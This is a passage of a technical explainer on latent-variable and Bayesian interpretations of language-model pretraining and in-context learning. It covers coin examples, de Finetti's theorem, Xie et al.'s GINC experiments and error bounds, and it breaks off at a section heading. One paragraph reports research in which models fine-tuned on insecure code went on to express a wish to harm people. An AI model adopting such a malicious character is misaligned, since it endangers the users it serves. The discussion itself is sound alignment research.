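# Latent variable interpretations of next-token pretraining in language models

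## What does it mean to read a language model as a latent variable model?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the network to a very large body of text with next-token prediction as the only objective. The text depends on its topic, task and author, although the objective has no explicit variables for them. Such unobserved quantities are called latent variables. Many researchers describe a pretrained model as if it combined expectations about which topic, task or author lies behind a text with knowledge of what text is likely given that topic, task or author.

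Researchers first described language models this way to explain in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 put its highest probability on "Polish" as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". They argued that documents have a consistent subject, so a model that predicts them well must infer from the early sentences what kind of document it is reading, and that a list of examples triggers the same inference. Five years later, some authors state the idea as fact. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) says of a model trained on synthetic languages, "Next-token prediction is thus Bayesian inference".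 That sentence can be read as several different claims, and whether it is true depends on which one is meant.

### Predicting one token at a time

Write a text as $x = x_1, \dots, x_T$. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. The rule is an identity that holds for any distribution, so a network that outputs next-token probabilities defines a distribution $q$ over complete texts. The product contains no latent variable. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) defines the recurrent language model, a forerunner of the transformer, by this same product and describes it as a model that "uses no latent variables".

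Training lowers the log loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over texts from the true distribution $p$, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So lowering the loss means bringing $q$ closer to $p$. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss even if they compute those outputs differently.

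### A prior and a conditional mapping

A latent variable model writes the distribution over texts in another way:

$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

(For a continuous $z$ the sum becomes an integral.) The factor $p(z)$ is the prior, the probability of each latent value before any text has appeared. The factor $p(x \mid z)$ is the conditional mapping, the distribution over text once the latent value is fixed; statisticians call it the likelihood. To generate a text, one draws a $z$ from the prior and then a text from the mapping. To predict one, one has to go the other way and work out from the visible tokens which $z$ is probably behind them. Bayes' rule gives the answer, the posterior:

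$$p(z \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(z)\, p(x_{<t} \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, p(x_{<t} \mid z')}$$

Averaging the mapping's next-token probabilities over the posterior yields the posterior predictive:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z p(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})\, p(z \mid x_{<t})$$

The left-hand side is also the factor in the chain rule. If a latent variable model generated the training text, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs the posterior predictive, because those are the true next-token probabilities. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) add in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that this holds in an ideal limit of unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimisation, and that any actual transformer only approximates it.

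The latent can be a sequence of states rather than a single label, as in a hidden Markov model. At each step, the process draws its next hidden state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, and emits a visible token. The posterior over the current state, given the tokens so far, is called the belief state. Xie and colleagues used latents at two levels. A document-wide "concept" sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which emits the words.

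### Two coins

Suppose somebody picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.8. The latent $z$ is the choice of coin, the prior is one half each, and the two biases make up the conditional mapping. After two heads, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.34} = 0.941$$

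and the predicted chance of a third head is

$$0.941 \times 0.8 + 0.059 \times 0.2 = 0.765$$

A predictor could output 0.765 without storing either the 0.941 or the 0.8 used in the Bayesian calculation. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the forecast depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up. A small table indexed by that difference gives the same forecasts as the Bayesian calculation: 0.5 for a difference of zero, 0.68 for one, 0.765 for two, 0.791 for three, and so on. Anyone could fill in the table by counting frequencies in a long record of past tosses, without knowing there were two coins.

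Cruder shortcuts also do well. After two heads, the correct forecast of 0.765 has an average log loss of 0.787 bits. A predictor that picks the likelier coin and forecasts 0.8 has a loss only about 0.005 bits higher. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a network averages over latent values.

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) makes a different point with nearly the same example, a hidden fair coin flip that each visible token copies with a fixed chance of error. Each token's probability is trivial to compute given the flip, but without it the next-token probability is an awkward ratio of sums of powers that grows more delicate as the sequence lengthens. Because the direct formula is harder, there is some reason to expect that a network trained to predict will find something equivalent to tracking the latent, though the example doesn't show that it must.

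### Latent variables built in, and latent variables read in

Some language models do contain a $z$. In a topic model, each document has its own hidden mixture of topics, and each topic is a distribution over words. In a variational autoencoder for text, an encoder network maps a sentence to a distribution over a vector $z$, and a decoder network generates the sentence given $z$. A term in the loss keeps the encoder's distributions close to a prior. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues built an early model of this kind from recurrent networks in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015).

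Some recent models still take this approach. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, guide a transformer decoder with latent vectors that follow an explicit prior. The system in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) learns the correspondence between latents and text first, and the prior in a second stage. In such a model, one can identify $p(z)$ and sample from it.

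An ordinary transformer has no explicit latent variable. Fleuret imagines one trained on positive and negative movie reviews. It would generate both kinds, but it would never draw a value for "positive" and then write accordingly. Fleuret writes that "Its only decisions are the choices of the tokens themselves", and the tone of the review stays implicit in the token probabilities until the words already written settle it. The latent reading of a transformer is therefore an interpretation, in which an observer proposes a $z$, a prior and a mapping, then checks how well the network fits them. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), which aims to make in-context learning more Bayesian, names as a major challenge that nobody knows or controls what the implicit latent variable is.

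Building a latent into a model does not guarantee that the model uses it, either. When Bowman and colleagues trained their autoencoder in the straightforward way, most runs ended with the encoder's posterior equal to the prior for every sentence, so $z$ carried no information and the decoder behaved like a plain language model, predicting just as well. $z$ carried information only after they weakened the decoder and phased in the KL term, and the model then did slightly worse than the baseline on their standard test (a negative log likelihood of 101 against 100). Those were small recurrent networks, but Fleuret's transformers behave similarly on a toy task. When $z$ can carry very little information, they act like ordinary transformers, and when it can carry more, $z$ records where in the sequence a pattern will appear.

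### Three claims

The *predictive claim* is that the model's outputs match the posterior predictive of a specified latent variable model. A claim that names no prior and no mapping cannot be false, because any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture, if only by giving $z$ a single possible value. In the two-coin example, the network should output 0.765 after two heads, and an output of 0.6 from a well-trained network would count against the claim.

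Nobody can compute the right answer for natural text, so the predictive claim has to be tested through its consequences. For exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on the order of their items, a Bayesian forecaster's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. The coin forecaster meets this condition because its forecast of 0.765 moves to 0.791 after another head and to 0.68 after a tail, and the weighted average of the two is 0.765. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) recounts that Falck and colleagues derived this condition for language models in 2024 and found violations. Such violations are evidence against the predictive claim wherever the data ought to be exchangeable.

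The *representational claim* is that the model's activations encode the posterior over the latents and that the model uses it. The table of head counts shows why correct predictions do not establish this. Authors nonetheless conflate claims about predictions with claims about representations. *Learning to Learn a Language* holds that inferring the language is the only way to reduce the loss, whereas *TabMosaic* (2026), describing the same kind of optimum, says the model marginalises the latent task "rather than inferring it explicitly".

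The coin example is a poor test. Its posterior is the forecast minus 0.2, divided by 0.6, so a linear probe (a linear regression that reads a quantity from the activations) would recover 0.941 from any network that represents its own forecast, including the table. A better test needs different posteriors that give the same forecast. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hidden Markov model that cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing is equally unsure among the three states. One who has seen "10" is unsure between two of them, and one who has seen "01" knows that the random bit comes next. All three observers give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next.

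A transformer can use the whole context at every position, so it might distinguish these cases when necessary without holding a distribution over states. Conversely, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a perfect token predictor's internal state can vary in any direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output, so the predictions don't determine that state.

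Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations of small transformers to the correct belief states, then repeated the fit with the belief states shuffled among the contexts. The real fit recovered the predicted pattern, while the shuffled one collapsed to a point. If the real fit had failed in the same way, that would have been evidence against a linear encoding. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes from earlier studies that a model does not necessarily use what a probe can read, so whether the model uses the encoded posterior needs a separate test. If researchers overwrite the encoded posterior and the outputs don't change, the model was not using it there.

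The *separability claim* is that the prior can change while the conditional mapping stays as it was, and the reverse. An encoded posterior does not imply it, since the posterior has already merged the two ingredients. A value of 0.941 for the 0.8 coin results from an even prior and two heads, but equally from a prior of 0.8 and one head. The same weights may serve both parts, in which case further training would disturb both. (More than one split can also fit the same distribution of text, so the claim has to say which prior and which mapping it means.)

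Suppose developers train the coin predictor further on data in which the 0.8 coin turns up nine times out of ten. If only the prior changes, the predicted probability of heads before any flips rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and it still falls to 0.20 after ten tails in a row because the bias learned for the other coin is still 0.2. If training instead leaves the prior even and raises the lower bias from 0.2 to 0.68, the initial prediction is again 0.74, but it falls only to 0.68 after ten tails. The second result is the kind that counts against separability, because the training data changed only how common each latent value is, yet predictions changed in a context that leaves no doubt about the latent value.

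### What depends on the answer

If the representational claim holds, interpretability researchers have reason to search a model's activations for posterior probabilities about its context, such as who is writing or what task the prompt sets. If only the predictive claim holds, the activations may not encode these probabilities, and a probe that seems to find them may be detecting a by-product of next-token prediction.

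The separability claim matters for predicting what further training will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats an AI assistant's character as the unknown, and treats post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) as evidence about it. The paper uses this idea to explain why models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests went on to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the code is evidence for a malicious character, so training on it raises the weight of that hypothesis in all contexts. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same replies are evidence only of following instructions, and the broad effect goes away.

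Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If training changes only which characters the model favors, one could forecast the side effects of a training set by asking which characters would have produced it. That forecast would be incomplete if training also changes what each character says.

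## Why would next-token training produce inference over latent variables?

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 records from the two-coin process, 500 from each coin. About 320 of the 0.8 coin's records begin with two heads, and about 20 of the 0.2 coin's do. A network trained only on the tosses therefore gets about 340 records that start this way. The next toss is heads in about 256 + 4 = 260 of them, or 76.5%, which matches the posterior predictive of 0.765 from the earlier calculation. Selecting the records that begin with two heads removes most of the 0.2 coin's records and leaves the two coins in their posterior proportions, without anyone applying Bayes' rule. Aswadi and colleagues call training data with this structure "Bayes-filtered".

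### From log loss to the posterior predictive

The same counting works for any latent variable model. Take one particular context $c$. The probability that the next token is $a$ is

$$p(a \mid c) = \frac{p(c, a)}{p(c)} = \frac{\sum_z p(z)\, p(c \mid z)\, p(a \mid z, c)}{p(c)} = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(a \mid z, c)$$

The last step is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior predictive. Now group the expected log loss of a network $q$ by context, with $p(c)$ as the probability that a training sequence begins with $c$:

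$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,[-\log q(a \mid c)] = \sum_c p(c)\,\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)\Big]$$

As before, the network can change only the KL terms, so to reach the lowest possible loss it must output the posterior predictive after every context that can occur in training sequences. The latent variable is not part of the loss and appears only when we write out the target $p(a \mid c)$. Aswadi and colleagues point out that this turns a usually intractable calculation into an optimisation problem that requires only samples.

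The result assumes enough capacity, enough data and perfect optimisation. It carries over to new text only if that text comes from the same process as the training data. Large models plausibly come close to meeting the first three conditions, but the fourth often fails because people write prompts unlike anything in the training set.

Because the loss weights each context by its probability $p(c)$, it barely constrains the network's predictions in rare contexts. If a context opens one training sequence in a million, and the network's prediction there is off by one bit of KL divergence, the total loss rises by a millionth of a bit. Where $p(c)$ is zero, the output has no effect on the loss. What a network does with a very unusual prompt therefore depends on how it generalises, which the derivation does not cover.

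Even an exact posterior predictive can do badly on unfamiliar data. If the two-coin forecaster sees tosses of a fair coin, which its prior excludes, it gives heads a probability of 0.79 whenever heads lead by three and 0.21 whenever tails lead by three, however many tosses it has seen. At a forecast of 0.8, its expected loss is 1.32 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows the coin is fair. More data doesn't fix this, because the fair coin starts with probability zero and no evidence can raise it.

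The derivation also leaves the mechanism open, since the table of head counts from the coin example satisfies it. Still, there is some reason to expect more than a lookup table. A vocabulary of 50 tokens gives about $10^{17}$ different ten-token contexts, too many for any training set to cover. To predict well after contexts that weren't in its training data, a network must treat many contexts alike. The posterior over latents, together with any recent tokens that still matter once the latent is known, is a sufficient summary for every future prediction. Good generalisation therefore requires something that serves the same function as the posterior, though the network needn't store the probabilities in any recognisable form.

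This argument is not specific to transformers. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* reports that transformers, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, another recurrent design) can all learn to approximate known Bayes-optimal predictors accurately. The test data came from sources whose statistics change at hidden moments, as those of natural language arguably do.

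### A latent variable from symmetry alone

So far we have assumed that a latent variable helped generate the data. For some sequences, a symmetry in the probabilities is enough to imply a latent variable without that assumption.

An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. After $r$ reds in $n$ draws, the probability that the next ball is red is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. This description has no hidden variable. The probability of red, blue, red is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac24 = \tfrac1{12}$, the same as that of red, red, blue, which is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. In general, the probability of a sequence depends only on its length and the number of reds, so the draws are exchangeable.

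De Finetti's theorem covers all infinite exchangeable sequences. It states that each of them has the same probabilities as a process that first draws a distribution at random and then draws every item independently from it. With two colours this becomes

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{r} (1-\theta)^{n-r}\, d\Pi(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the long-run fraction of reds and $\Pi$ is a prior over it. For the urn, $\Pi$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the integral for two reds and one blue is again $\tfrac1{12}$. Someone who sees only the draws cannot tell the urn from a coin whose unknown bias came from a uniform prior. The prior is a property of the predictions, regardless of the physical process behind them. Aswadi and colleagues base a measurement method on this. They let a trained network generate a long continuation and treat its token frequencies as one draw of the latent.

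The theorem requires the sequence to be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. If the original urn's two balls, one red and one blue, are drawn without replacement, red–blue and blue–red each have probability one half. That pair of draws is exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws gives both red–red and blue–blue probability zero. So a language model whose predictions were exchangeable within its context window would still not meet the theorem's condition exactly.

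Diaconis and Freedman proved a version for Markov chains, in which the next token depends on the current one. The symmetry is weaker. Two sequences must have equal probability if they start with the same token and contain each adjacent pair equally often. AABAB and ABAAB are such a pair: both start with A and contain AA once, AB twice and BA once. If every token also recurs infinitely often, there is a random table of transition probabilities $Q$ such that

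$$p(x_2, \dots, x_n \mid x_1) = \int \prod_{a,b} Q_{ab}^{\,N_{ab}}\, d\Pi(Q)$$

where $N_{ab}$ counts how often $b$ directly follows $a$. The latent is now the whole table.

Ordinary text has neither symmetry. Shuffling the words of a sentence usually destroys it, which rules out exchangeability. The Markov version fails too, because "The man ate the soup in the kitchen" and "the soup in the man ate the kitchen" start with the same word and contain the same adjacent pairs, but any decent language model gives them very different probabilities. A list of independent examples in a prompt is closer to exchangeable, since the order of the examples usually carries no meaning, and the martingale tests of large language models rely on such lists. For running text, researchers have to propose a latent structure and argue for it.

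### Prompts as odd documents

Xie and colleagues, as described earlier, modelled pretraining documents as a mixture of hidden Markov models, with one concept $z$ per document.

Unlike a pretraining document, a prompt for in-context learning contains $n$ independent examples of $k$ tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, followed by a test input without its answer. All the examples share one concept $z^*$, but each starts from a fresh hidden state. In the paper's example, biographies run from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt that lists names and nationalities jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies almost never do. The prompt is improbable even under the right concept, so it isn't obvious that the posterior will settle on that concept.

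To see when it does, compare every concept with $z^*$:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; \sum_z p(y \mid \text{prompt}, z)\; \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid z)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid z^*)}\; p(z)$$

The ratio is 1 for $z^*$. For any other concept, it equals $\exp(n\, r_n(z))$, where $r_n(z)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n(z)$ approaches a negative number as examples accumulate, the ratio shrinks exponentially and the wrong concept's term in the sum approaches zero.

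The sign of $r_n(z)$ depends on two opposing effects. Inside an example, the tokens favour $z^*$ on average, and the expected evidence from the $j$-th token is a KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}_j(z^* \| z)$, between the prompt's next-token distribution and the one under $z$. At the joins between examples the evidence can mislead, because an unnatural jump may happen to be less improbable under a wrong concept. Xie and colleagues bound the misleading evidence per example by two terms. One, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$, allows for examples that begin in an unusual hidden state, and the other, $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$, allows for concepts that produce delimiters at different rates. The concept $z^*$ is distinguishable if

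$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(z^* \| z) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} \qquad \text{for every } z \neq z^*$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each example carries 3 units of evidence (in natural logarithms) and its join can cancel at most 1 of them. Then each example eventually cuts the relative weight of the wrong concept by a factor of at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and five examples cut it by a factor of about 22,000. Adding examples doesn't help satisfy the condition, because each one brings its own join. Longer examples do help, because they add evidence without adding joins.

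Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the most probable answer according to the pretraining distribution converges to the best answer for the prompt as $n$ grows. The theorem does not guarantee that the probability assigned to this answer is correct. Concepts too similar to $z^*$ to meet the condition make similar predictions, and under further assumptions the extra error shrinks roughly as $1/k$.

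They also tested how example length affects GPT-3's accuracy at completing passages. On short test passages, accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones. Repeating the short examples to match the length of the long ones gave 69.6%, so length alone did not cause the difference. The result is in the predicted direction, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence.

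The proof assumes that $z^*$ is among the concepts in the prior and that every hidden state can follow every other under $z^*$, so that no join has zero probability. The most doubtful assumption is that the network matches the pretraining distribution exactly, even on prompts, where $p(c)$ is tiny and training constrains the network least. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* that this assumption hides the relationship between pretraining and in-context learning.

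### The GINC experiment

To test the theory on real networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (the Generative IN-Context learning dataset), with 5 equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities (analogous to Einstein) with one of ten properties (analogous to nationality), and the pair determines the token. Entities change slowly within a document. Each concept is a table of probabilities for moving from one property to the next.

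They trained small GPT-2-style transformers and LSTMs on these documents, then tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable token, so a perfect score was possible in principle. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

A 4-layer transformer failed to learn in context when its training data contained only one concept. It also failed after training on random transitions, which include every possible step from token to token but no persistent concept. And a transformer trained on the normal data failed on prompts from five new concepts. A Bayesian forecaster gives some of the same results: with one concept in the prior there is nothing to infer about the concept, and a concept missing from the prior stays at probability zero. But a network that matched the prompt against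 five memorised patterns and used the closest one would fail on new concepts too. These ablations show that the latent structure of the data matters. They are much weaker evidence about what the network computes. (Transformers trained on many more tasks can depart from their training prior and handle new ones.)

The comparison between networks is more awkward for the theory. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, the results, averaged over five training runs, were:

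| Network | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4% |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1% |

Xie and colleagues take the results for the two larger transformers as a sign that size improves in-context learning beyond its effect on the loss. However, the intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 the 12-layer model does slightly better than the 16-layer one (98.4% against 98.1%). The LSTM is stronger evidence that in-context learning depends on more than the loss, because it has a quarter of the 16-layer model's parameters and a slightly higher loss, but answers 11 percentage points more of the prompts correctly.

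If every network matched the pretraining distribution exactly, as the theory assumes, they would all give the same answers. These networks evidently don't. Above the minimum, validation loss averages errors over contexts from documents, whereas accuracy depends on errors in contexts that documents almost never contain. Two networks with the same loss can therefore distribute their errors very differently and differ in accuracy. This is consistent with the derivation from log loss, but the theory describes an ideal predictor and doesn't explain how well a given network will learn in context. Architecture seems to account for much of the difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits from its similarity to a hidden Markov model, which also carries a state forward and updates it at each token.

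The 4-layer transformer was also sensitive to the order of examples. In each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across the 24 possible orders. This is not clear evidence against a Bayesian account, because under a hidden Markov model the end of one example affects the probability of the next, so the exact posterior predictive can depend on order too. Measuring how much of the variation is the network's own error would require running the exact predictor on the same orders.

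In one variant of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the distracting structure of the prompt, which fits their proof, where the joins between examples can be misleading.

### How large is the error?

Later theorists relaxed the assumptions. Wies and colleagues, for example, replace the hidden Markov models with a general mixture of tasks, provided that the tasks are distinguishable and none is too rare. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys several of these proofs, including theirs, and cautions that the theoretical results on in-context learning apply to simplified architectures and controlled synthetic settings.

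Zhang and colleagues describe an ideally trained model as performing Bayesian model averaging, which is the posterior predictive under another name. Their result does not depend on the network's architecture, and they note that this partly explains why Xie's LSTMs could learn in context. They also bound the price of not knowing the latent. The argument is short. The probability of a sequence under the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

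$$p(x_{1:t}) \ge p(z)\, p(x_{1:t} \mid z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(x_{1:t}) \le -\log p(x_{1:t} \mid z) + \log \frac{1}{p(z)}$$

A Bayesian forecaster's total loss therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knew $z$ from the start by at most $\log(1/p(z))$, however long the sequence is. For predictions of the answers in a prompt with $t$ examples, the average excess is at most $\log(1/p(z))/t$. With 64 examples, this bound is 0.036 bits per example if there are five equally likely concepts, and 0.31 bits if the concept has a prior probability of one in a million. The bound is larger for rarer concepts, but it grows only logarithmically with $1/p(z)$, and the bound on the average shrinks as examples are added.

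For an imperfect network the bound has a second part. Up to constants, and on average over prompts,

$$\text{excess loss per example} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(1/p(z^*))}{t} + \kappa\, \Delta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ is the network's average error on pretraining text, which falls with more data and, under smoothness assumptions, with greater depth. The factor $\kappa$ quantifies the mismatch problem by limiting how many times more common a prompt may be in use than in pretraining. If a prompt is a million times more common in use, $\kappa$ is at least a million, and the bound is useful only if the pretraining error is well below a millionth. If the prompt never occurs in pretraining, there is no bound. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text without numbers or mathematical symbols, which would struggle to compute 2 × 3.

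The paper also connects the averaging to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. For a linear task with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a modified form of attention computes the posterior mean prediction exactly. Under further assumptions, standard attention matches this prediction up to a constant factor as the number of examples goes to infinity. These results show that attention can express this kind of inference, at least in a special case and in the limit, but not that training finds that solution.

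Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study the prediction of numbers instead of words. Each prompt has a hidden function $f$, which belongs to one of $T$ families, such as linear functions. The network sees noisy input–output pairs and must predict the function's value at a new input. Under squared loss the best prediction is the posterior mean, $B$, and the error of any bounded predictor $M$ splits in two:

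$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - M)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - B)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{context})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

The cross term vanishes because $B$ is the average of $f$ given the context. The resulting decomposition is the squared-loss counterpart of splitting log loss into KL divergence and entropy. It holds for any predictor, good or bad, so it cannot by itself show that in-context learning is Bayesian. The claim in the title depends on the paper's proof that the Bayes gap shrinks with training.

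For $N$ training prompts of $L$ examples each, they bound the expected gap, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, by

$$m^{-2s/d} + \frac{m}{NL} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $s$ (at most 1) measures how smooth the Bayes predictor is, and $d$ is the dimension of the input plus one. More features allow a finer approximation but need more data to estimate. At the best choice of $m$, the first two terms shrink as $(NL)^{-2s/(d+2s)}$. That is slow when inputs have many dimensions. With $s = 1$ and 20-dimensional inputs, halving this part of the bound takes about 2,900 times as many training examples. (An actual network may of course do much better than an upper bound.)

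The proof also assumes bounded, independent inputs and a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight, so its output doesn't depend on the order of the examples. This is harmless here because the examples are exchangeable, so the Bayes predictor doesn't depend on their order either. Wakayama and Suzuki note that if the examples were dependent, the Bayes predictor would depend on order, and a network might then need unequal attention to match it.

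The posterior variance doesn't depend on the network, and only more context reduces it. Wakayama and Suzuki show that it is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the lowest worst-case error achievable when the right family is known. The second comes from not knowing the family, and it falls exponentially with the number of examples. As in Xie's proof, this requires each example to carry, on average, some evidence against every wrong family.

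Wakayama and Suzuki tested the predictions by training a standard GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions, for which they could compute the exact Bayes predictor. The trained network followed this predictor closely, and about three examples were often enough to identify the function family. A formula using the product of the number of prompts and their length, $NL$, as in their bound, explained 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes gap. A formula using only the number of prompts explained 3%, and one using only their length explained 2%. They read this as support for the general form of the bound, but not for its exact exponents.

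Wakayama and Suzuki also analyse prompts whose inputs differ in distribution from those in training. The Bayes gap then changes at most in proportion to the distance between the two distributions. The tasks themselves must still come from the training mixture, so the result does not cover new kinds of task. The mixture has a fixed, finite number of families. If the families stay equally easy to tell apart, the context needed to identify one grows only with the logarithm of their number. Natural text may contain an unlimited number of tasks, many of them nearly alike. To handle this, they propose replacing the count with a measure of the task space's complexity, but leave that to future work.

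## Is the split into a prior and a conditional mapping unique?

Xie and colleagues, and the theorists who followed them, start from a given latent variable and ask whether a network will infer it. Researchers studying a trained network instead start from its distribution over texts and have to work out which latents, prior and mapping it contains. Without further restrictions, there are always many combinations that fit the distribution.

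Two extreme decompositions work for any distribution $p(x)$. In the first, $z$ has a single possible value with prior probability 1, so the mapping $p(x \mid z)$ is simply $p(x)$ and the posterior never changes. In the second, every possible document has its own latent value. The prior of each value is the probability of its document, and the mapping produces that document with certainty, so each new token rules out all the values whose documents continue differently. Both decompositions give the same next-token probabilities. Between these extremes, any way of grouping documents gives another valid decomposition, even grouping them by whether the number of commas is odd. The prior is then the total probability of each group, and the mapping is the distribution within it.

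This is a problem for the separability claim. Further training can change only the mapping in the one-value decomposition, because the single value always has probability 1, and only the prior in the one-value-per-document decomposition. So it is meaningless to say that post-training changed the prior but not the mapping without first restricting the latents or the form of the mapping. For example, one could allow only a few latent values, require the tokens to be independent given $z$, or tie $z$ to something recorded separately, such as the author's name.

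### Two priors that agree for three flips

Even a strict restriction on the mapping can leave the prior undetermined. Suppose the mapping must be a coin with a fixed bias $\theta$, flipped independently each time. One model has a uniform prior on $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which gives the same probabilities as the urn with one red and one blue ball. A second model has two equally likely coins with biases 0.211 and 0.789 (exactly $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$).

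The probability of a particular sequence with $r$ heads in $n$ flips is the average of $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}$ over the prior. That expression is a polynomial of degree $n$, so its average depends on the prior only through the first $n$ moments, the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^n$:

| Prior | $\theta$ | $\theta^2$ | $\theta^3$ | $\theta^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
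| Two coins | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/36 = 0.194 |

The two priors have the same first three moments, so the models give the same probability to every sequence of up to three flips. They first differ at four flips, where the probability of four heads is 0.200 under the uniform prior and 0.194 under the two-coin prior.

The posteriors differ much earlier. After two heads, both models give a third head a probability of 0.75, but the uniform model gives a 27% chance to a bias above 0.9, while the two-coin model rules such a bias out. Changing the prior also affects the two models differently. Reweighting the two coins cannot raise a forecast above 0.789, whereas a new prior over the whole range can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

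We cannot distinguish the models from records of three flips or fewer, however many we have. With records of four flips we can, but when the uniform model is true, each record provides on average only 0.008 bits of evidence for it, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 800 records. A single long record can provide far more evidence. For example, a sequence of 100 flips with 50 heads is about 80 million times as probable under the uniform prior as under the two coins.

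The same ambiguity exists at any finite length. By Gaussian quadrature, a result from numerical integration, some set of $m$ weighted coins matches the first $2m-1$ moments of any prior on the bias. A mixture of 500 coins can therefore give every sequence of up to 999 flips the same probability as a uniform prior does, and make the same predictions after any context of up to 998 flips. Only the infinite list of moments determines the prior. Behaviour on prompts with a handful of examples is thus poor evidence about how many tasks a network distinguishes or how it weights them. Researchers who recover a prior by sampling from a network therefore have reason to generate long continuations.

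### When hidden states can be recovered

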